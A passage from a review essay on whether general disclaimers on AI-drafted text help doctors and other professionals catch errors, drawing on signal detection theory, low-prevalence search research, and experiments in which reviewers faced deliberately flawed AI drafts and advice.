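*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that studies can't separate the two changes if they report only accuracy or only how often people agree with the AI. In the example, the general warning reduces correct decisions from 86 to about 77, even though the reviewer catches more errors.

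The assumption most open to doubt is that a general disclaimer moves only the threshold. If it prompts the doctor to open the older notes, the new evidence also raises her sensitivity. A disclaimer that leads to verification could therefore increase the errors caught without adding false alarms, whereas one that produces only suspicion should increase both.

### Why reviewers miss rare errors

People tend to miss what they seldom encounter. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants searched for a target that appeared in either 50 per cent or 1 per cent of trials. They missed 7 per cent of the common targets and 30 per cent of the rare ones.

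People seem to miss rare targets mainly because they raise their threshold for reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people demanded much more evidence before reporting a rare target, while their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets did not reliably change. The size of the shift is uncertain because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. Professional searchers, such as radiologists and airport screeners, did not differ reliably from novices, so expertise may offer little protection.

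If the same happens with text, a more accurate drafting tool will gradually undo the effect of its disclaimer. The doctor still sees the same line on the screen, but she finds that the drafts are nearly always fine. In the numerical example, raising the threshold by 0.5 would reduce the share of faulty drafts she catches from 50 to 31 per cent. Patients could still be safer overall. If only 1 draft in 100 were faulty, she would miss fewer than one error per 100 drafts on average, compared with five before, though she would be more likely to miss any given error.

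Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. Doctors rarely get such prompt feedback, so laboratory results may exaggerate the problem for them. But careful doctors also get feedback each time they check and find nothing wrong, and they learn from it that checking is unnecessary.

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) instead attribute missed rare targets mainly to wandering attention, based on 60 members of the public who searched for targets present in either 10 or 50 per cent of trials. The two explanations call for different remedies. If the threshold is too high, a better estimate of the error rate might lower it, and a general disclaimer could supply that estimate. A reviewer whose mind has wandered needs an interruption, which a disclaimer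 that never changes doesn't provide.

All of this evidence comes from visual search, where the target is visible. *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) extended the idea to cybersecurity. But reviewing a draft adds another difficulty, because the fault may be a fact that the draft leaves out.

### The cost of checking

A doctor can notice a disclaimer, believe it and still decide not to check. Suppose that comparing a draft with the full record takes four minutes and always reveals any error. Checking 100 drafts then takes 400 minutes. That is 40 minutes per error found if 10 drafts are faulty, and 400 if only one is. A general disclaimer doesn't change these times. In the first case, the invented mark would direct her to 15 drafts, where she would find six errors at ten minutes each and miss the other four. With a link that opened the relevant note and cut each check to one minute,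 she could check all 100 drafts and find all ten errors, also at ten minutes each.

In the model, this is a failure of motivation. Cranor expects users to ignore a message if they mind the delay more than the risk. The doctor's choice may be reasonable for her and bad for the patient, because she spends the time and the patient suffers the harm. Employers could pay for more careful review. But the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, an account of work by the Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, explains that motivating people to oversee AI may become more expensive as the AI improves, because they have to stay alert for errors that rarely occur.

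### Predictions for the evidence

These arguments lead to predictions that experiments and workplace records can test.

| Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| The effect of a one-time notice fades | Reviewers catch as many extra errors months later as on the first day |
| A general disclaimer changes little, or makes reviewers challenge sound and faulty drafts alike | They catch more errors without more false alarms |
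| A general disclaimer has most effect on people who overestimate the tool | It has the same effect on people who already know the error rate |
| A specific cue helps reviewers to separate faulty drafts from sound ones | They challenge more of both, with no gain in sensitivity |
| Reviewers miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer, even with a standing notice | The share they miss stays the same |
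| Making a check quicker increases verification more than adding a reminder does | The reminder works as well or better |

The theory makes no single prediction about repeated warnings, because seeing a notice again strengthens memory of it but weakens attention to it. A reminder each morning might help a doctor who has forgotten her training but do nothing for a colleague who has seen the same sentence on her screen all year.

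## Experiments on professionals reviewing AI drafts that contain errors

In the experiment closest to the ibuprofen case, doctors missed most of the errors in AI drafts. Biro and colleagues (2025), from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory, recruited 20 practising primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area. In a simulation, each physician reviewed and edited AI-generated replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the replies contained errors, which are described in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One misspelled a medicine's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

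For each of the four errors, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to correct it adequately, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Only one physician corrected all four. PcMED Project reports that physicians missed an average of about two-thirds of the faulty drafts.

Between 35 and 45 per cent of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since 65 to 75 per cent missed each error, another 20 to 40 per cent must have edited the draft and left the error in it. A reminder to review the draft might have helped the physicians who sent it unedited, but those who edited it were already reviewing it and needed to know what to look for.

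Effort may explain some of the misses. Correcting the reply about ketoacidosis means rewriting it and telling the parent to seek emergency care. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from AI. The participants, whom the report does not identify as professionals, were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. But effort can't explain every miss, because at least 13 of Biro's physicians also missed the misspelled medicine name, which takes a few seconds to fix.

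The errors also differ in how visible they are. The misspelling is visible in the reply itself, but a doctor can notice that a reply fails to address the blood clot or the ketoacidosis only by comparing it with the patient's message. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, concludes from simulation studies that omissions may be particularly hard to spot. Biro's experiment found at most a small difference, since 15 physicians missed the ketoacidosis and at least 13 missed each of the other errors, but four errors are too few to settle whether omissions are harder to spot.

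Human review can work much better than this. *For the record* also cites a study in which it reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. Those errors were probably easier to catch because a misheard word often makes no sense in context, and the reviewer can compare it with what the speaker said. A language model's reply about a stomach bug can read well even when it is wrong.

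After the task, 90 per cent of the physicians in Biro's study agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, 75 per cent that they were safe to use and 70 per cent that they were accurate. Yet 19 of the 20 had sent at least one reply containing an error, so a hospital that asked its doctors whether they were reviewing drafts well enough would probably be wrongly reassured.

Neither Medical Economics nor PcMED Project mentions a disclaimer on the drafts. The survey used the term "AI drafts", so the physicians knew by the end of the experiment at the latest that AI had written them. All 20 physicians reviewed AI drafts, and no comparison group wrote its own replies or saw a different notice. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many would have overlooked the blood clot without an AI draft, or whether a disclaimer would have helped or was present and failed.

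The miss rate could be higher or lower in ordinary work than in the simulation. Four of the 18 drafts contained errors, which is a high rate, and doctors may miss a larger share when errors are rarer. Biro and colleagues suggest that vigilance declined even in their simulation, because most drafts were sound. But doctors at work may miss a smaller share because they often know the patient and are responsible for what happens next. In live pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*.

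The planted errors resemble those that language models make. In a study that Mass General Brigham describes, six radiation oncologists answered questions from 100 invented cancer patients and later edited GPT-4's answers to the same questions. They judged that 7.1 per cent of GPT-4's answers could put the patient at risk if left unedited, and 0.6 per cent could put the patient at risk of death. These answers usually failed to tell the patient urgently enough to seek care, as did Biro's reply about the blood clot.

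The edited answers in this study were closer in length and content to GPT-4's drafts than to the answers the oncologists wrote themselves. The oncologists didn't know whether a person or GPT-4 had written the drafts, and in 31 per cent of cases they believed a person had. A draft can therefore influence what a doctor sends even if she doesn't particularly trust AI. This influence isn't necessarily bad, since the doctors often kept educational material they seemed to find useful.

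### Wrong suggestions and the effect of expertise

Diagnostic experiments show the role of expertise more clearly, because each case has a right answer and researchers can compare readers with different levels of expertise. Most of these experiments use a short suggestion, such as a category or a mark on a scan, which is easier to score than a drafted reply but makes the task less similar to reviewing a draft.

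Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast finding is. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a newly developed AI product, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. As Sánchez explains, the first ten were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The correct suggestions at the start had the opposite role to a disclaimer, because they taught the radiologists early on to trust the system.

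Two later experiments also separated their participants by experience. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested nine readers on brain scans in which the AI marked some harmless features as aneurysms (dangerous bulges in an artery). In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with the line "AI estimated malignancy risk" and a percentage. About half of the estimates were deliberately wrong. Ten residents were early in their training, and ten were advanced and had completed a rotation in breast imaging.

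| Experiment and measure | Least experienced | Moderately experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch: mammograms rated correctly, with right and then wrong suggestions | 79.7% → 19.8% | 81.3% → 24.8% | 82.3% → 45.5% |
| Aneurysms: scans with a false AI finding rated as unremarkable, without and then with AI | 63.3% → 23.3% | 60.0% → 46.7% | 63.3% → 63.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman: correct choice of next step, with right and then wrong estimates | 77.3% → 45.3% | No such group | 90.7% → 89.3% |

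The least experienced readers lost the most accuracy in each experiment. Among the most experienced, Dratsch's radiologists lost 37 percentage points, while the other two groups lost almost nothing. Greater experience in those two groups can't explain the difference, because Dratsch's very experienced radiologists had presumably read far more mammograms than any resident.

The design of the experiments is a better explanation. Dratsch's radiologists had just seen the system get ten cases right. The residents had no such introduction, and the wrong estimates they saw were off by 33 to 80 percentage points. They also worked from written findings, so anyone who knew the rules of the scale could check the estimate directly against the findings. The form asked them to rate their confidence in the AI's estimate in every case, which may have encouraged doubt. The groups are also small, with 30 readings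 per group for the aneurysm readers and 75 per group and condition for the residents.

Dratsch's figures also need care because they compare mammograms with right and wrong suggestions, so the higher figure may include help from the right ones. A comparison with unaided work is fairer. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study that makes this comparison, in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers detected a median of 71 per cent without AI and 39 per cent with it. The study is small, but it suggests that an AI's failure to flag a cancer can lead experts to miss one they would otherwise have found. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports a similar result from a simulation with 223 health professionals, who were less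 accurate with wrong AI advice than with none.

Wrong advice also did harm in a larger study by Jabbour and colleagues, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. They showed 572 American clinicians nine written cases of hospital patients, and systematically biased AI made the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate.

In Dusunceli Atman and colleagues' study, early-stage residents' median confidence on a scale from 1 to 5 was 4 for right estimates and 3 for wrong ones. They seem to have sensed a problem, yet they chose the correct next step in fewer than half of the cases with wrong estimates. Advanced residents' median confidence dropped from 5 to 1, and their decisions hardly changed. A disclaimer might have made the early-stage residents more doubtful, but it couldn't have taught them how to manage a suspicious lump. Even with right estimates, the early-stage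 residents gave the correct BI-RADS category in only 57.3 per cent of cases.

Experts seem to resist AI errors best when they form their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, led by Orson Xu, in which nearly 800 people diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning. When the tool was wrong, its explanations reduced lay people's accuracy by about 21 per cent. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did, and primary care physicians' accuracy held steady. But physicians, too, deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before making their own judgement.

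This finding may help explain why Xu's physicians were resilient while Biro's, who came from the same branch of medicine, missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Biro's physicians started from a finished draft. The tasks differ in other ways too. Xu's physicians knew they had to make a diagnosis, whereas Biro's had to realise that a message about a child's upset stomach called for one.

Practice with an AI tool may not be enough to correct over-reliance on it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) reports that physicians, like other people, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. If so, hospitals can't count on senior doctors to discover the tool's weaknesses from their own cases, and have some reason to tell them about those weaknesses.

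### Physicians trained to evaluate AI critically

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically, so the doctors had received a much fuller caution than any login screen provides.

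The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ordinary reference works and, if they wished, GPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians, chosen at random, had access to the unchanged recommendations, and the other half had access to recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know the group assignments scored the answers for the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

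Physicians given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed set also reduced the share of cases in which the physician's first-choice diagnosis was right, from 90.5 to 76.1 per cent.

The errors probably did more harm in the faulty cases than these averages suggest. If the scores cover all six cases and the errors affected only three, the adjusted loss in those three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 per cent of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some avoided its errors by not using it. Some physicians may also have noticed an error, lost faith in the tool and then ignored sound recommendations. Part of the loss would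 then come from relying on ChatGPT too little, and the average score doesn't separate this from the loss caused by relying on it too much.

Like a one-time notice, the course came before the task, and the physicians had to remember it. Its long and explicit caution did not prevent harm from wrong advice. A short notice at login gives a doctor far less information, so it is unlikely to prevent the harm by itself.

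The trial can't show how much the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians might have lost 28 points on average to the same errors, which would mean the course halved the damage, or they might have lost the same 14 points as the trained ones, which would mean it made no difference. Sánchez makes the same objection and concludes that the trial neither estimates the effect of training nor shows that training is ineffective. To measure the effect, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to training or no training, then give both groups the same flawed advice.

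The course is also not fully comparable to a login notice, because twenty hours on what language models can do and how to prompt them may have made some physicians more willing to use them, whereas a disclaimer only cautions. The trial tested everyone only once, so it can't show how quickly the effect of a caution fades. A smaller concern is the trial's size. The registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists an enrolment of 50, while the published abstract gives 44.

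### What the reviewers knew about the AI

Almost none of these experiments were designed to test a notice. The next table lists the notices that published accounts mention, so an experiment marked "None reported" could still have had a standing notice on the screen.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Information about the AI | Disclaimer | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biro | 20 primary care physicians | Survey referred to AI drafts | None reported | None |
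| Mass General Brigham | 6 radiation oncologists | Not told whether a person or AI wrote the draft | None reported | The doctors' own replies |
| Dratsch | 27 radiologists | Told that the suggestions came from a new AI product | None reported | Right suggestions |
| Eye-tracking study | 10 breast-screening readers | AI prompts on the images | None reported | The same readers without AI |
| Aneurysm study | 9 readers of brain scans | AI marks on the scans | None reported | The same readers without AI |
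| Dusunceli Atman | 20 radiology residents | AI label on every estimate | None reported | Right estimates |
| Jabbour | 572 clinicians | Some AI output came with image-based explanations | None reported | Not stated in the news account |
| Xu | Nearly 800 people, from lay people to physicians | AI explained its reasoning | None reported | Right advice, and a different order |
| Qazi | 44 physicians | 20-hour course beforehand | None reported | Unaltered recommendations |

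The high miss rates in this table show that professionals follow wrong AI output or overlook its omissions. They are not evidence that disclaimers fail, because none of the studies compared reviewers who saw a disclaimer with reviewers who did not. Even if all of Biro's physicians had seen a line saying that AI can make mistakes, we could not tell whether they would have missed more errors without it.

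The experiments cast doubt on whether knowing that a text comes from AI is enough to make a professional careful. Dratsch's radiologists and the residents knew that AI was the source and were still misled. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice impaired physicians' diagnoses to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert. Doctors who are unsure may find it hard to dismiss a plausible suggestion, whoever made it.

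*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a recent trial that did include a group without any cue. Its design was much like that of Qazi's trial, with 72 AI-trained physicians, six cases and deliberate errors in three of ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. Both groups saw the errors, but the control group saw the recommendations alone, while the other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic-light colour for the recommendation. Three other language models supplied the ratings.

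The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Everyone had received AI training, so information at the moment of use evidently helped beyond the training itself. But the same physicians saw both the general benchmark figure and the specific traffic light. The trial therefore can't show whether a general statement about accuracy would have helped without the traffic light, which we would need to know to judge ordinary disclaimers.

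### Lawyers, programmers and civil servants

Comparable experiments outside medicine are hard to find, and the closest studies in law used students. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students in India and found that those who had come across invented citations reported checking AI output more often. Finding an invented citation may teach students to check, in which case a vivid example would be more useful than a bland disclaimer. It is equally possible that students who check more find more invented citations. The survey relied on students' own accounts of their habits, and the paper leaves practising advocates and judges to future research.

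At the University of Minnesota, Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz ran a randomised trial with about 100 second- and third-year law students. According to Midwest Frontier AI, one group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from the start of the task and the other used it only as a final editor. The trial did not compare disclaimers, but it bears on the order effect that Xu found among physicians, because the second group had to reason through the problem first.

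*How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026) presents a plan to study how professionals decide whether to accept generated code. It cites earlier research in which developers tended to avoid the work of understanding code when their priority was finishing the task. Programmers can at least check code by running it and its tests, which doctors can't do with a draft reply, but tests catch only the faults that someone thought to test for.

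*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports a field experiment in which people used generative AI to extract information from complex documents and to analyse data. The effect on performance varied even within each type of task, and the study advises public servants not to use the output verbatim. The experiment measured how useful the tool was and did not test whether users notice planted errors. Experiments on auditors reviewing flawed AI text are even harder to find.

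The medical miss rates may not apply to these professions. A lawyer can check in a database within a minute whether a cited case exists, whereas Biro's physicians had to notice a danger that the draft never mentioned. Lawyers might therefore catch invented cases more often, if they look them up. A draft that leaves out an unfavourable precedent would be closer to the reply that didn't mention the blood clot, since no link in the text would lead the lawyer to the missing case.

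## Randomised tests of general disclaimers on AI answers

Unlike the studies of physicians, a few experiments have randomly assigned people to see either a general disclaimer or none. These experiments recruited students, crowdworkers and members of the public, but no practising professionals. The medical students among them are the closest match to the doctor in the ibuprofen example.

### Medical students and the ChatGPT warning

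Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 fourth-year medical students three written cases, each with two possible diagnoses. For each case, students chose a diagnosis, read feedback, presented as ChatGPT's, explaining why the other was correct, and could then switch. One group, chosen at random, saw ChatGPT's usual warning displayed prominently with the feedback, and the other saw no warning.

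The warning barely affected how often students switched diagnoses. They changed 15.9 per cent of their diagnoses with it and 15.3 per cent without it. The odds of switching were 9 per cent higher in the warned group (odds ratio 1.09, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59).

That interval is too wide to justify the word "fail" in the paper's title. Given the unwarned group's switching rate of 15.3 per cent, it implies a rate of roughly 8 to 32 per cent in the warned group, so the data are compatible with the warning either halving or doubling advice-taking. The interval is wide because students rarely switched. If the groups were the same size, the students in each made 279 decisions and changed only 43 or 44 of them. A trial needs about 680 independent decisions per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 15 to 10 per cent, and three decisions by the same student are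 not independent.

Kiyak and colleagues suggest that the students already saw ChatGPT as so lacking in credibility that a warning could hardly lower their opinion further. They support this by comparing the students' average weight of advice, 0.15, with an average of 0.30 in earlier research on advice-taking. The comparison is rough because the students had only two diagnoses to choose from and could not move part of the way towards the advice. Their weight of advice is therefore little more than the share who switched. People who estimate a number can compromise, which may raise the average.

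Students may also have kept their first answer for reasons other than low credibility. The researchers wrote each case to include signs of both diagnoses, so a student's first choice was always defensible, and the student had just committed to it. Even a student who thought highly of ChatGPT could reasonably have kept the original answer.

If the explanation is right, though, it limits what we can infer from the trial about professionals. The physicians in Biro's study trusted the AI drafts and missed most of the errors, so a warning might help them more than it helped students who were already ignoring ChatGPT.

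A more basic problem is that the cases were ambiguous, so ChatGPT's advice was never clearly wrong and neither switching nor staying could be judged a mistake. The trial therefore measures whether a warning makes people take less advice, not whether it helps them catch errors. Medical students are vulnerable to errors when a case has a right answer. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of 111 novices, found that misleading AI explanations lowered their diagnostic accuracy.

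The warning may have affected how students thought. Among those who kept their diagnosis, 60 per cent of the warned group explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51 per cent of the others (p = 0.059). Having to explain a disagreement may lead a doctor to examine a draft more closely, but in this study the extra explanations did not come with different decisions.

### A disclaimer at the end of every answer

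The more encouraging results come from two experiments at the University of Toronto that put the disclaimer inside the output. The first, *Disclosures & Disclaimers* by Bo, Kumar and colleagues, studied 199 students who completed an assignment in an upper-year database course in spring 2024. The students answered a question about locking protocols, the rules that keep simultaneous users of a database from corrupting its contents. They could then revise their answers with a chatbot tutor built on GPT-4. Marks on the assignment counted as a bonus towards the course grade.

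For some randomly chosen students, the researchers instructed the tutor to end each reply by stating its limitations and asking the student to be careful about accuracy. GPT-4 wrote these disclaimers, so the wording could vary between replies. In a typical example, the tutor asked the student to verify the information because it might not know the full context.

The tutor was bad at this question, which the researchers had not planned. Several options could be correct, or none, and the tutor tended to agree with whichever option a student asked about. Revising their answers lowered students' marks on average, but students became more confident in their answers. Marks fell by 0.05 out of 1.0 with the disclaimer and by 0.14 without it (p = 0.06). Students with the disclaimer also changed slightly fewer choices, 1.04 on average compared with 1.26 (p = 0.19).

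If the disclaimer had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 6 times in 100 (p = 0.06), so the result is not statistically significant at the usual cut-off of 0.05. Assuming groups of equal size, the published averages and standard deviations give a 95 per cent confidence interval for the benefit of about 0 to 0.18 marks. The disclaimer may well have protected some students, though its effect may have been close to zero.

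Bo, Kumar and colleagues draw a firmer conclusion. They write in their abstract that disclaimers "may effectively mitigate" over-reliance, which is fair, but in their discussion they say that disclaimers improved students' performance and encourage designers to adopt them. Performance got worse in both groups, though by less in one. In a later paper, two of the same researchers cite the classroom result as a reduction in over-reliance without mentioning the p-value, which makes the finding seem more certain than it is.

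Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because the tutor's advice was mostly harmful on this question. A disclaimer that made students ignore the tutor altogether would have looked like a success, though with a better tutor it might have lowered their marks. The instruction to add a disclaimer was also part of the prompt for the whole conversation, so it could have changed the rest of the tutor's replies as well as their last line.

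The chat records add a little evidence about the students' behaviour. Those who saw disclaimers wrote longer messages, averaging 26 words against 22 (p = 0.03). The researchers suggest that the disclaimers prompted students to explain themselves more fully, and they reproduce a conversation in which a student challenged the tutor's first answer. The challenge shows scepticism, but asking the same chatbot again does not verify its answer. In their comments, several students asked for citations or links to the course material so that they could check the answers, but none mentioned the disclaimer.

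### The same kind of disclaimer with good and bad advice

The second Toronto experiment avoids the biggest weakness of the classroom study by giving participants good and bad advice equally often. Bo, Wan and Anderson gave each of 400 crowdworkers two logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to estimate. The workers answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The disclaimer closely resembled the typical one in the classroom study, but its wording stayed the same throughout.

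The researchers also tested two alternative designs. Uncertainty highlighting used red ("uncertain") and pink ("slightly uncertain") to mark words to which the model had assigned a low probability. The implicit answer left out the recommendation, so participants had to work it out themselves. On the LSAT questions, the advice argued for an option without naming it, and in the jar task it omitted the last step of the calculation.

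The table shows the results. An estimate counts as reliance if the person moved it more than halfway to the advice. The last column is calculated from the published rates using the signal detection formula, with rejected bad advice as hits and rejected good advice as false alarms. A higher figure means people were better at telling good advice from bad.

| Task and design | Good advice followed | Bad advice rejected | Appropriate reliance ratio | Sensitivity, calculated |
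|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT, plain advice | 66% | 44% | 1.17 | 0.26 |
| LSAT, disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 1.62 | 0.70 |
| LSAT, highlighting | 52% | 62% | 1.35 | 0.36 |
| LSAT, implicit answer | 58% | 63% | 1.54 | 0.53 |
| Jars, plain advice | 80% | 39% | 1.32 | 0.56 |
| Jars, disclaimer | 74% | 47% | 1.38 | 0.57 |
| Jars, highlighting | 80% | 42% | 1.37 | 0.64 |
| Jars, implicit answer | 45% | 55% | 1.01 | 0.00 |

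On the LSAT questions, people who saw the disclaimer rejected more of the bad advice and followed slightly more of the good. Their appropriate reliance ratio rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). This goes against the theoretical prediction that a general disclaimer makes people challenge sound and faulty output alike. The prediction held on the jars, where the disclaimer group rejected more bad advice but also followed less good advice, though neither change was statistically significant. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell good advice from bad, was the same as with plain advice.

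The difference between the tasks may explain this. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a person who doubts the AI's argument can reread the passage and find the flaw. A person who doubts the AI's estimate of the beans in a jar has little to go on, because many of the beans are hidden in the photograph. The researchers had asked participants not to consult outside sources, so the disclaimer's advice to verify the information could only lead them to think again, which was enough on the LSAT questions.

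The LSAT result is fragile, however. It is the only significant result among twelve comparisons of the ratio (each of the three designs was tested once on the LSAT questions and three times on the jars, using different definitions of reliance). If none of the designs worked, chance would produce about 0.6 such results on average. The p-values also appear to come from one-sided tests, since the paper gives 0.5 for a comparison of two rates that are both 0.8, where a two-sided test would give about 1. A two-sided test of the LSAT result would give a p-value of roughly 0.08, close to the figure from the classroom. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the designs and plain advice.

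Both alternative designs made people significantly more likely to reject bad advice on the LSAT questions, but also seemed to discourage them from following good advice. The highlighting may have confused participants. A language model can assign a word a low probability merely because it could have phrased the same point in several ways, so a red word does not necessarily mark a doubtful claim. The researchers did not tell participants how the coloured words were chosen. Participants who saw the highlighting rated the AI's advice as less accurate and less helpful than those who saw plain advice did.

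The implicit answer had greater drawbacks. In the jar task, people followed only 45 per cent of the good advice, compared with 80 per cent when they saw the recommended number. They also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they took over their own first answer. Many seem to have decided that the calculation wasn't worth the trouble. The disclaimer added hardly any time, which is an argument for using it even if its benefit is small.

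The disclaimer may also have helped people judge their own answers on the LSAT. Those who followed the AI's advice gained less confidence when the advice was bad than when it was good (p = 0.04). No other design produced this pattern on the LSAT questions. Across all groups, people gained more confidence after wrong decisions about whether to rely on the AI than after right ones.

Bo, Wan and Anderson doubt that the benefit would last. Each participant saw the disclaimer at most four times, and half of them finished the experiment in less than ten minutes. A doctor who answers forty messages a day would see that many disclaimers within minutes. The researchers expect people to stop noticing a fixed message over long use, and think that disclaimers may work best with new users or with tools that people open only occasionally, such as a tutoring chatbot. They suggest varying the wording, or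 showing the message only when the error rate is particularly high.

### More attention without better conclusions

Most of these experiments attach the disclaimer to the answer, but *Mind Over Machine* (Schneider and Kharlamova, 2025) describes a pilot study of ChatGPT's standing notice. When the researchers made the notice more visible, people took longer to respond and did more to monitor and control their own thinking. This suggests that the ordinary notice is not prominent enough to get much attention, and it gives employers some reason to use Microsoft's option to put Copilot's disclaimer in bold. But people can spend longer on an answer and still get it wrong, and a pilot cannot show whether they would still notice a bold disclaimer after a month.

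The pilot, the medical students' explanations and the longer messages in the classroom together suggest that a disclaimer can make people think a little harder, but not necessarily that it makes them trust the text less. In three experiments on AI-generated scientific information, Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle (2025), in *Always Check Important Information!*, found no difference in how readers perceived the text between a basic disclaimer and none. In the third experiment, a more detailed notice raised the text's credibility, whether it described AI's strengths or its limitations.

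Oddly, a description of AI's weaknesses made a text more credible. One respondent in Todkar's small survey said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased confidence in the information. A company that admits faults may also seem honest about everything else. But the notice about strengths had the same effect, so any extra background may have reassured readers. In the first of the three experiments, credibility did not differ between readers who learned about strengths and those who learned about limitations, so the reversal needs replication before anyone designs disclaimers around it. All these results come from ratings rather than observed behaviour.

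Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, measured both trust and the influence of a misleading text. Their first experiment involved 603 American adults, most of whom read a one-sided article, written by ChatGPT and lightly edited, arguing that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. Participants then rated their agreement with statements about the subject and their trust in AI-generated information on 0–10 scales.

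Among those told that ChatGPT had written the article, one group first read a 174-word passage explaining why AI makes errors. It covered biased training data, invented claims and the software's inability to tell true from false. Another group saw ChatGPT's usual disclaimer after the article. The passage lowered trust in AI-generated information in general, while the disclaimer did not lower it significantly. Neither reduced the article's influence on people's views about tax.

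This null result is more informative than the one from the medical students. A Bayesian analysis found the data nearly six times as likely if the disclaimer had no effect on the article's influence as they would be if it had one. The researchers class this as moderate evidence of no effect.

The advance passage is the more interesting failure because it changed people's beliefs as a warning should in theory. They had to spend a minimum time on each page, and after reading it they trusted AI less. But the article they read a few minutes later still persuaded them. Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers didn't know enough economics to see what was wrong with its arguments.

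Their second experiment, with 620 adults, supports this explanation. It used a new article with invented experts and statistics, and a longer advance warning that specifically mentioned such inventions. The warning again lowered trust without significantly reducing the article's influence (p = 0.071). A 77-word correction after the article did reduce its influence. The correction told readers that fact-checkers had found the arguments misleading, and summarised the main criticisms of the theory. Readers who received both the warning and the correction were statistically indistinguishable from those who had never seen the misleading arguments. The correction alone and the warning alone did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that the correction worked better.

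A hospital cannot attach a correction to an error that nobody has found. General doubt about AI helps a doctor reviewing a draft only if she knows enough to act on it. Spearing's readers lacked training in economics, whereas she is trained in medicine, but training alone doesn't tell her about a patient's kidney diagnosis recorded two years ago.

### Why the experiments disagree

Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures for organisations to introduce but have the weakest and most mixed effects. They see more promise in information about where a system tends to fail. Their judgement on general warnings rests on little evidence, since only three of the 18 studies in their table tested one: the trial with medical students, the first experiment by Spearing and colleagues, and the crowdworker study. The next table compares these with the classroom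 experiment.

| Experiment | Participants | Wording | Could they check the answer? | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiyak | 186 medical students | ChatGPT's own | Both diagnoses were defensible | None detected, wide interval |
| Bo and Kumar | 199 computing students | Verify, as the tutor may lack context | Yes, from course material | Smaller loss of marks, p = 0.06 |
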